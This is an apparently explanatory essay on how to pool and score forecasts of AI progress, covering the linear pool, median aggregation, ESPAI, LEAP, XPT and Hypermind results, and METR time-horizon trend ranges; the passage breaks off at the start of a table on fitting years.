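At the start of 2040, Ana is certain that the milestone has arrived and Ben is certain that it hasn't, so the average probability is 50%. The averaged range is wider than either person's own, because it has to cover Ana's early dates and Ben's late ones. Statisticians call this method the linear pool. With weights w that add up to 1, it is

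F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

where Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone arrives by time t. It describes the uncertainty of someone who picks one forecaster at random and then draws a date from that person's forecast.

Averaging the years gives a range whose width is the average of the two widths, so the disagreement between Ana and Ben doesn't widen it. If Ben moved his whole forecast 50 years later, the averaged range would move 25 years later and stay 20 years wide.

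The median of two numbers is by convention their midpoint, so taking medians of two forecasts only reproduces the averages above. Suppose a third person, Cara, spreads her belief evenly over 2035 to 2055, so that her 10%, 50% and 90% years are 2037, 2045 and 2053. Her curve lies between the other two everywhere, so the median forecast of the three is hers, with a range of 16 years. Averaging the three people's probabilities instead gives 2033, 2043 and 2068. The median year is only two years earlier, but the range is more than twice as wide, at 35 years.

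The median of the probabilities and the median of the years always give the same curve when the number of people is odd, and any difference is negligible with hundreds of people. Adamczewski chose the median for this reason. Averaging the years doesn't work on ESPAI data, because the few answers of "never", entered as 100 million years, raise the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI to about 457,000 years, while the median is 50.

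Some forecasting researchers recommend another average, the geometric mean of the odds, because it gives more weight to extreme probabilities. In an example from AI Impacts, two forecasts of 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5%. If the 1% becomes 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many ESPAI respondents gave 0% or 100%. The analyst therefore has to cap the extreme answers first, and the cap then largely determines the result. The ordinary mean of the ESPAI curves is roughly what the geometric method gives with answers capped at 10% and 90%, which is a severe cap for a survey that asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

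### Why a pool of calibrated forecasters is underconfident

The linear pool widens ranges even when each forecaster's range is already well calibrated. Suppose that next year's score on some AI benchmark is the sum of two independent parts, one from better hardware and one from better algorithms, and that each part follows a standard bell curve. One forecaster knows only the hardware part, and the other knows only the algorithms part. Each forecaster's 80% range contains the outcome 80% of the time, but the 80% range of their averaged distribution contains it 96% of the time.

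We can see why by recording, for each forecast, the probability it gave to values below the actual outcome. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pool's number is the average of the two forecasters' numbers, and averages of numbers that don't move together bunch in the middle. In this example the two numbers are independent, so their average is below 0.1 only when their sum is below 0.2, which happens with probability 0.2²/2, or 2%. The average is above 0.9 with the same probability, which leaves 96% of outcomes inside the pool's 80% range.

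Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that, in general, if several calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, any weighted average of their distributions with positive weights has a variance below 1/12 on this measure and is therefore too wide. Averaging the forecasters' quantiles, as in the average of Ana's and Ben's years, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the benchmark example, the 80% range from the averaged quantiles contains the outcome 93% of the time. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that both methods are underconfident when the individual forecasts are realistic. The linear pool's underconfidence grows in proportion to the disagreement.

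The two benchmark forecasters could work out the exact score by sharing what they know. Averaging their curves loses that information. Gneiting and Ranjan describe combining the underlying information as the theoretical ideal, but survey respondents report only their probabilities.

The widening can help, though, because real forecasters are often too confident. Suppose both benchmark forecasters halve the spread they report. Their own 80% ranges then contain the outcome only 48% of the time, but the 80% range from their averaged distribution contains it about 80% of the time, because the widening happens to offset their overconfidence. Gneiting and Ranjan think overconfidence helps explain why the linear pool has worked so well in practice.

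The cancellation depends on the forecasters disagreeing. If both knew only the hardware part and both halved their spread, their forecasts would be identical, and the average would contain the outcome 48% of the time, just as each forecast does. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, contains the same warning about overconfident experts with similar views. AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so averaging their forecasts may not make the range wide enough.

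Statisticians can correct a pooled forecast in several ways, such as trimming away some forecasts before averaging, or stretching or narrowing the pooled curve until its past ranges would have had the right coverage. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) proposes more flexible weights that recalibrate the pool while combining the forecasts. These corrections generally need past forecasts with known outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) deals with forecasts of when something will happen, the same form as an AI arrival date, and usually estimates the weights from such a record. Weather forecasters collect new outcomes every day, but HLMI can arrive only once, so the best available substitute is probably the same researchers' record on nearer milestones. ESPAI included 39 narrower tasks, and the 2023 forecast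 gave all but four of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

### How the method changes the ESPAI dates

Adamczewski marked the 20%, 50% and 80% years on the curves from Grace and colleagues, which average probabilities. Adamczewski then compared those curves with a new one that takes medians and gives the HLMI and FAOL answers equal weight.

| Curve | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
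|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL median in this table is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published, probably because Adamczewski rewrote the analysis code from scratch. The difference is small compared with the others in the table.

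Adding the much later FAOL answers narrowed the range from 79 years for HLMI alone to 55 years for the combined forecast, which is an effect of using the median. By 2110 the published HLMI curve has reached 80% and the FAOL curve 50%, so an equal average of the two gives 65%. Averaging would therefore put the combined 80% date well after 2110, while Adamczewski's curve reaches 80% in 2103.

The difference comes mostly from doubters. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance of full automation by some year, the average for that year can't go much above 75%, however sure everyone else is. The average FAOL curve therefore doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Doubters don't hold down the median once more than half of the respondents are confident, and the minority who expect full automation very soon don't raise it in the early years. So the median curve starts rising later than the average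 and reaches high probabilities earlier. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for all four individual occupations in the survey.

Whether the narrower curve is better depends on whether the doubters know something the other respondents don't, which the survey can't show. Adamczewski rated the switch to medians as having a high impact on the numbers, but had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. Taking the median may also remove the extra width that compensates for individuals' overconfidence.

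Adamczewski was more confident about showing how much people disagree. In the combined data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities of 1% to 60% for automation by 2048 and 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. Neither the median curve nor the average shows this spread. The case for merging the HLMI and FAOL questions is more practical. Of seven later papers that cited the 2023 results for either question, six gave only the HLMI dates, so without a combined figure, readers tend to see only the earlier dates.

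### Three ranges around one median

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, also has to combine many people's answers. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each expert gave 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and the median of the 50% quantiles was 18%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports three ranges around that number.

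| Range | How the panel's answers produce it | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' medians | 21 points |
| 9% to 28% | The median of their 25% quantiles and the median of their 75% quantiles | 19 points |
| 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of the pooled distribution | 27.3 points |

The range of 9% to 30% shows only the spread of opinion among the experts. A quarter of them had a median of 9% or lower, and a quarter had 30% or higher.

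The range of 9% to 28% shows how unsure a typical expert is but leaves out how much experts disagree. If every expert gave a range ten points wide, this range would also be ten points wide, however far apart the experts' ranges were. Murphy and colleagues warn against treating it as an ordinary confidence interval. It may not match any single expert's range, since the 9% and the 28% can come from different people.

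Only the pooled range combines both, and it is the only one of the three that could serve as the panel's forecast, with a 50% chance of containing the outcome. If all the distributions were bell curves, the square of the pooled width would roughly equal the sum of the squares of the other two widths. The square root of 21² + 19² is about 28, close to the actual 27.3. The same pattern appears in the panel's question about the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030. Around a median of 20%, the experts' medians run from 10% to 40%, the typical expert's range from 8% to 35%, and the pooled range from 6.9% to 46.2%.

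To build the pool, Murphy and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each expert's answers when the quantity had an upper and a lower limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution when it had only one. The beta has two parameters for three answers, so like the gamma in ESPAI, it usually can't match all three exactly. They had to guess the distribution below each expert's 25% quantile and above the 75% quantile, and they caution that the tails may be less reliable. An 80% range from this pool would therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape. ESPAI asked some respondents directly for their 10% and 90% dates, so its 80% ranges have a firmer basis.

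None of the three ranges accounts for a mistake that the whole panel shares. The question included a starting value of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study. The study's later version has a figure of about 4.1% for late 2024. If the low starting value pulled everyone's forecast down, it would have lowered all three ranges.

The choice of range also matters for arrival dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These are a typical expert's quantiles, so they leave out disagreement among the experts. They also assume that a majority of the panel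 will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance is some years after 2050. The multiplication is approximate because the medians come from different people.

### How much of the range is disagreement

Murphy and colleagues measure the two sources of spread with the law of total variance. If person i has weight wᵢ, a mean forecast μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and μ is the weighted average of the means, the variance of the pool is

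total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the average of the individual variances, which measures uncertainty within forecasters. The second is the variance of their means, which measures disagreement between forecasters. Ana's variance is 8.3 and Ben's is 133.3, for an average of 70.8. Their means, 2035 and 2060, are each 12.5 years from the average, so the variance of the means is 156.3. The total is about 227, of which 31% is uncertainty and 69% is disagreement.

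For the work-hours question, individual experts' uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement between experts for 47%. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so uncertainty alone would give about 16 points and disagreement alone about 15. Across all LEAP questions where experts could express uncertainty, uncertainty accounts for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. A chart that shows only the experts' medians therefore leaves out about half of the variance, and so does a typical expert's own range.

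The split between uncertainty and disagreement changes with the horizon. For work hours in 2025, the standard deviation was only 5.7 points and 65% of the variance was within experts. For 2030, the experts were less sure and further apart, but their disagreement grew faster than their uncertainty. Relative to its uncertainty, the public disagrees more than the experts do, with only 37% of the variance within individuals. That could mean that members of the public have more varied views or that their ranges are too narrow, and the formula can't distinguish the two. The same ambiguity applies to the experts, because overconfident people give narrow ranges, which make disagreement a larger share of the variance.

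Variance also gives extra weight to extreme values, so the percentages depend partly on the tails that Murphy and colleagues had to assume. The split between uncertainty and disagreement is best read as roughly equal.

Murphy and colleagues present the pool as a picture of the full range of expert belief. They say it isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, citing the result on calibrated forecasters and similar findings by Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013). If each expert were well calibrated, a pool with this much disagreement would clearly be too wide.

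Analysts can also break disagreement down by subject. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated experts' disagreement about how fast AI will progress from their disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and found that most of it was about the economic effects. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore do little to narrow the pooled range for economic growth or employment.

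## How experts' and tournament forecasters' ranges compared with events

The cleanest way to find out whether ranges improve AI forecasts would be to ask a random half of a group of forecasters for single numbers and the other half for ranges, then score both halves against the outcomes. Nobody appears to have published such a study. ESPAI also split its respondents at random, but it compared two ways of asking for a range.

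The existing records therefore can't show whether thinking about a lower and an upper bound improves people's medians. They do show how often outcomes fell inside the ranges and whether they fell above or below the medians, but only for a few questions, most of them about language models' test scores.

### Dates that researchers gave for single tasks

Since 2016, ESPAI respondents have forecast when AI will be able to do tasks such as translating text or folding laundry, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. These forecasts are hard to score because Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year, whether or not any lab chose to. A task can therefore become feasible years before anyone demonstrates it. The 2023 round also kept every task from 2016, including any that the survey team thought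 machines could already do, and respondents still gave future dates for those.

Translation is one of the easier forecasts to compare with events. The milestone is to translate about as well as someone who is fluent in both languages but has no training as a translator. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the median answers of 26 researchers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. Counted from the first ESPAI in 2016, that gives a range of 2019 to 2031 with a median of 2023. Counted from 2019, when Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey, it gives 2022 to 2034 with a median of 2026. If AI reached the milestone with GPT-4 in 2023, that date is inside both ranges.

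The forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee could instead miss because progress was too slow. Fourteen researchers gave a median of 10 years for a 90% chance, which is 2026 counting from 2016. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers still treated laundry folding as a task for the coming decade. The range will have missed if no robot can do it by the end of 2026.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI an even chance by 2050 of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. AI helped prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The survey's task required a system to work without further human input, so it is debatable whether this proof fully qualifies, but the median was still about 24 years too late.

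The range came much closer to the actual date than the median did. In the same survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reached 10% after 4 years and 50% after 24. If the curve for open problems had the same proportions, it reached 10% after about 4.5 years, in early 2028, and an 80% range would have missed by little more than a year. The researchers probably gave what happened a 5% to 10% chance, but anyone who read only "2050" would think they had ruled it out.

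Even the person who wrote a forecast can find it difficult to decide when a milestone has been reached. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits ten predictions from January 2026, including one that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By mid-2026 the forecaster had judged this prediction plainly wrong, but then looked closer and found the case more ambiguous.

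Scoring only the milestones that have already been reached also introduces selection bias. Among tasks with similar forecasts, these are the ones that became feasible early, so even perfectly calibrated forecasters would appear to have underestimated the pace of progress. The fair method is to pick a date, add up the probabilities that respondents gave to each of the 39 tasks being feasible by then, and compare the total with the number that were. This requires someone to judge whether each task was feasible, including those that nobody has attempted.

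Revisions between rounds can be used as a rough substitute for comparison with events, since a forecaster with well-centred dates should move them earlier about as often as later. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year. That suggests the 2022 dates were somewhat late, though ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and may account for most of the movement.

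One long-range quantile can now be checked too. In 2016 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. This is very little evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten.

### The Hypermind contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting company Hypermind, competing for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. They gave probability distributions, so their ranges can be checked as well as their central forecasts. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional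 exams. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool the system.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The forecasters did not expect MATH scores to reach 52% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold, because the best score at the time was 6.9%.

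If four calibrated 90% ranges were independent, two or more would miss only about 5% of the time. However, the MATH result depended on chance timing. The language model Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and its makers announced it on the day the question closed. If they had waited a day, the forecasters would have overestimated the score by almost six points, and it might well have fallen within the 90% range.

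Hypermind's interface capped the spread of the distributions that forecasters could enter, but this explains at most part of why their ranges were too narrow. Eli Lifland, who took part, later thought that freer ranges might have included the MMLU result but would very probably still have missed the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid a separate forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score, with no limit on the shape of the answer. The June 2022 score was already at around the 75% quantile of that forecast.

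Looking at earlier benchmarks might have helped forecasters more than better software. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. When only a couple of models have attempted a new test, the first scores are a poor guide to later ones, so the upper end of a forecast range should be far above them.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported on the second year and added other forecasters. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41% quantile of Steinhardt's forecast from a year earlier. The best MMLU score was at the 66% quantile. The MATH result also fell within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, which was narrower than Steinhardt's, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% in the summer of 2022, when Steinhardt estimated that combining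 two existing methods would already give about 74%.

The Metaculus crowd was slightly too optimistic about MATH that year. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gave a median of 76.3% and a middle 50% range of 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was about one point below that range. This is not a serious miss for a 50% range, and the forecast had moved far from those made in 2021. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd about level with his own forecasts and ahead of everyone else in the comparison.

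### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger tournament, the XPT, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on the risks in question and superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments. They forecast 172 quantities and events and tried to persuade one another. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved. Four of these concerned AI's scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long texts) and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

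| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are most naturally read as the chance that each group gave to a result at least that high or that early, and that reading allows a rough calculation of coverage. An outcome with a 9.3% chance of being reached is just above the 90% quantile, and so just outside an 80% range. The superforecasters' 80% ranges contained one of the four outcomes, and the domain experts' contained three. With 90% ranges, the superforecasters' would have contained three and the experts' all four. Four questions can establish little about anyone's coverage, since moving from 80% to 90% ranges triples the superforecasters' count.

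Minerva appeared during the tournament. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had already reached. They raised their forecasts by the final stage. The AI experts forecast higher scores from the start, perhaps because more of them had already heard of Minerva's result.

Steinhardt noted that the AI experts' forecasts were narrower than the superforecasters', measured from the median to the 95% quantile. The experts still did better, because their medians were higher. Steinhardt's own forecast for 2024 had almost the same median for MATH as the experts' (80.7% compared with 80%), but his 95% quantile was higher, at 97.5% compared with 95%. He attributed the difference to practice, since most novices underestimate how wide a 95% range has to be.

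The XPT experts weren't typical of their fields. According to comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, and 19% of the superforecasters did. The comments also quote the full paper's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists tend to pay close attention to AI, so the experts' better medians may be partly due to who signed up and who stayed.

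Over all 38 questions, experts and tournament forecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts and tournament forecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

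The simple rules did well largely because of the choice of questions. Many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, where a forecast of no change is hard to beat. On MATH, a no-change forecast made when the tournament opened would have predicted a score of about 7%, which was far too low. Trend extension is the more interesting comparison for AI, and many published AI forecasts use it.

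The participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year, the experts' was 0.60 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

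### Forecasts with medians only, and ranges without outcomes

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the medians with the results, which leaves out the information in a forecast's range. The participants were mostly early in their careers and much more bullish than the researchers in ESPAI, with half expecting HLMI by 2030.

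| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these medians were almost exact and one was too high. The Cybench result was 20 points above the median forecast, but without ranges it is impossible to tell how surprising that was to the forecasters.

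The same survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the starting figure in the question, $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Even a forecaster who had tripled that figure would have reached only $19.2 billion. Some RE-Bench forecasts were higher than the average maximum score of about 1.82 implied by the survey's own background notes. Asking those forecasters for an upper bound might have prompted them to look for the limit.

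Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, collected only ranges. Readers gave 90% ranges for 30 quantities in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to grade any of them in February 2025, but Carlini could show that many were too narrow, because they contradicted one another. On one question, the ranges were so scattered that no outcome could fall inside more than half of them.

This check doesn't require outcomes. For each question, the ceiling on the group's coverage is the largest share of ranges that contain the same value. A ceiling of 50% on one question doesn't prove that the readers are overconfident in general, because a calibrated group can do badly on a single question. But if the ceiling averages below 90% over all the questions, the group can't be calibrated, whatever happens in 2027.

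### LEAP's questions and early results

LEAP surveys its 339 experts every month, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. Murphy and colleagues ask panellists for a probability when the outcome is an event, such as AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. For most quantities they ask for three quantiles, as they did for work hours. Some questions take a single answer, with no way to express uncertainty.

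Most of the questions run to 2030 or 2040, and the institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel as a whole. A few forecasts can already be compared with what happened.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the experts' median for 2030 about five years early.

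The score is noisy because, according to a reader's comment under the post, the hard part had only 15 problems. When the survey went out, the best four models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems, so it was too low by three. If a model can solve a fifth of such problems on average, its score will vary by about ten percentage points from one set of 15 to another. A record is also the highest score among many models, so it tends to include some luck. A forecaster who knew this would have raised the upper quantile considerably, even without expecting faster progress in AI.

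In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median for December. The experts' median would also prove too low unless the record rose by less than a tenth in the remaining seven months or so. The Planned Obsolescence forecaster, who had predicted METR's 50%-success horizon in January, likewise thought by early March that the prediction was clearly too low.

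The panel's near and distant forecasts don't fit together well either. The median expert expected a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 within eight months, which is 1.2 doublings. The median expert also gave an even chance that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030, only another 1.2 doublings over the following three or four years. The superforecasters' date for 8 hours was 2028. Some experts may have expected a real slowdown, but the mismatch could also come from experts extending the trend for the near question and choosing a cautious round date for the far one.

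In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated between August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave 60% by 2040. A quarter gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. The experts' figure for 2027 was reportedly 10%.

The proof came about 14 months after the survey. The question should resolve as yes because it counts substantial help. If the figure of 10% is right, the experts' 10% quantile was 2027 and their median was a few years before 2040, so the proof came slightly before the start of an 80% range. One miss is weak evidence, but this is another result that came early.

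### Why several misses can count as one

If the misses on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities in the XPT table for the four outcomes would multiply to about 1 in 32,000, and the domain experts' to about 1 in 500. In that case, neither group could claim to be calibrated.

But the outcomes weren't independent. According to Steinhardt's report on June 2023, GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on mathematics set the MATH record. If fast progress in language models would bring all four outcomes and slower progress might bring none, the chance of all four could be as high as the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% (1 in 43) for superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts. The truth is somewhere between these upper limits and the chances under independence, probably much closer to the upper limits.

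The usual correction for correlated errors makes this more exact. If n forecast errors all have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent errors. Four errors with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Twenty errors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9. Adding more language benchmarks for the same year therefore barely improves the test. A question about something else, like the robustness of image classifiers, is worth more, and that was the one benchmark in the Hypermind contest where progress fell short of the median.

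A forecaster who misses once has time to learn from it, so the same surprise can't explain a later miss in the same direction. Forecasters' records on repeat misses are mixed. The Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU in both 2022 and 2023, which is hard to excuse. By 2023 the Metaculus crowd had raised its forecasts so far that it overshot on MATH. The AI Digest's respondents got benchmark medians for 2025 roughly right. In late 2025, LEAP's experts were again too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, even though the institute had published the XPT's misses a few months earlier.

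### Too narrow, or centred too low?

Outcomes should fall outside forecast ranges at both ends if the ranges are too narrow but well centred, and mostly at the top if the ranges are centred too low. Of the 16 benchmark and Olympiad results in this section, 13 were higher or earlier than the median forecast, compared with about eight expected from well-centred medians. The 16 comprise four from Hypermind's first year, two from Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023, four from the XPT superforecasters, five from the AI Digest and one from LiveCodeBench Pro. MATH and MMLU appear three times each, so the 16 results are equivalent to far fewer independent ones, but the tendency to forecast too little progress is clear enough.

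In the XPT's benchmark forecasts, where the ranges were centred seems to have mattered more than how wide they were. If the superforecasters' distributions had been bell curves, widening them by a little over half would have brought all four outcomes inside their 80% ranges, but all four would still have been above the median. The domain experts had narrower ranges but higher medians, and needed much less widening.

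This may not hold for AI forecasts generally. Metaculus reviewed all of its AI forecasts and found that they robustly beat naive baselines. An earlier analysis of its AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred. Researchers also write about the benchmarks where something surprising happened. Carlini's readers disagreed with one another so much that their ranges were plainly too narrow, whether or not their medians were accurate.

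For these questions, the width and location of a forecast are also harder to separate than with a bell curve. A question about the best score so far can't resolve below the current record. In April 2026, the lowest possible value for the year-end time horizon was 1.5 hours, and after 8 May it was 3.1 hours. Because all the uncertainty is above the record, stretching a range equally in both directions puts half of the extra width on values that can't occur. The 2021 MATH forecasts lacked a long upper tail. Adding one would have raised their mean and widened their range but hardly moved their median.

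## Ranges computed from trends and simulation models

Forecasters can choose the ends of a range by judgement or calculate them from a fitted trend or a simulation model. Calculating them still requires judgement about which data, curve and inputs to use. Most of the recent calculations for AI start from METR's time horizons.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to complete a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, analysts fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

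p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8.

METR computes its error bars by bootstrapping. It draws random samples of its own tasks and runs, with replacement, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval shows how far the estimate might move with a different set of similar tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, using a suite enlarged from 170 tasks to 228. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) quotes METR's figures for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

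| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The last interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 can't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the others. When a model completes nearly every task, its results set a lower bound on its time horizon but barely limit how high it could be. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

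The range from 5.3 to 66 hours reflects uncertainty about the horizon of a model that already exists. If horizons double every four months, that range is equivalent to about 15 months of progress, so this uncertainty alone can make a forecast wrong by more than a year.

### From a doubling time to a range

METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, with a logarithmic vertical axis, and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a chart means a constant doubling time. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months, then after m months it is

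h₀ × 2^(m/D)

and it reaches a target H after D × log₂(H/h₀) months. A range for D therefore gives a range for the future horizon or for the date of a target.

In an invented example, the best model today has a horizon of 3 hours, and the doubling time is between 4 and 7 months. A horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, is 5.7 doublings away, so models would reach it in 23 to 40 months.

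That calculation treats the 3 hours as exact. Suppose the measurement could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The last column gives the approximate combined ranges, assuming the two errors are independent and both ranges have the same stated probability.

| Forecast | Uncertain doubling time only | Uncertain starting horizon as well |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon after one year | 10 to 24 hours | 7 to 35 hours |
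| Horizon after two years | 32 to 192 hours | 25 to 243 hours |
| Time until a 160-hour horizon | 23 to 40 months | 21 to 42 months |

Measurement error is a larger problem than error in the doubling time for the one-year forecast. It hardly matters for the date of the 160-hour horizon, because a factor-of-two measurement error amounts to only one doubling out of nearly six, while an error in the doubling time adds up over every doubling.

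### Which years to fit

METR's estimates from January 2026 show how much the interval around a doubling time depends on which years the analyst includes. The first row uses the original suite and the others use the new one.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
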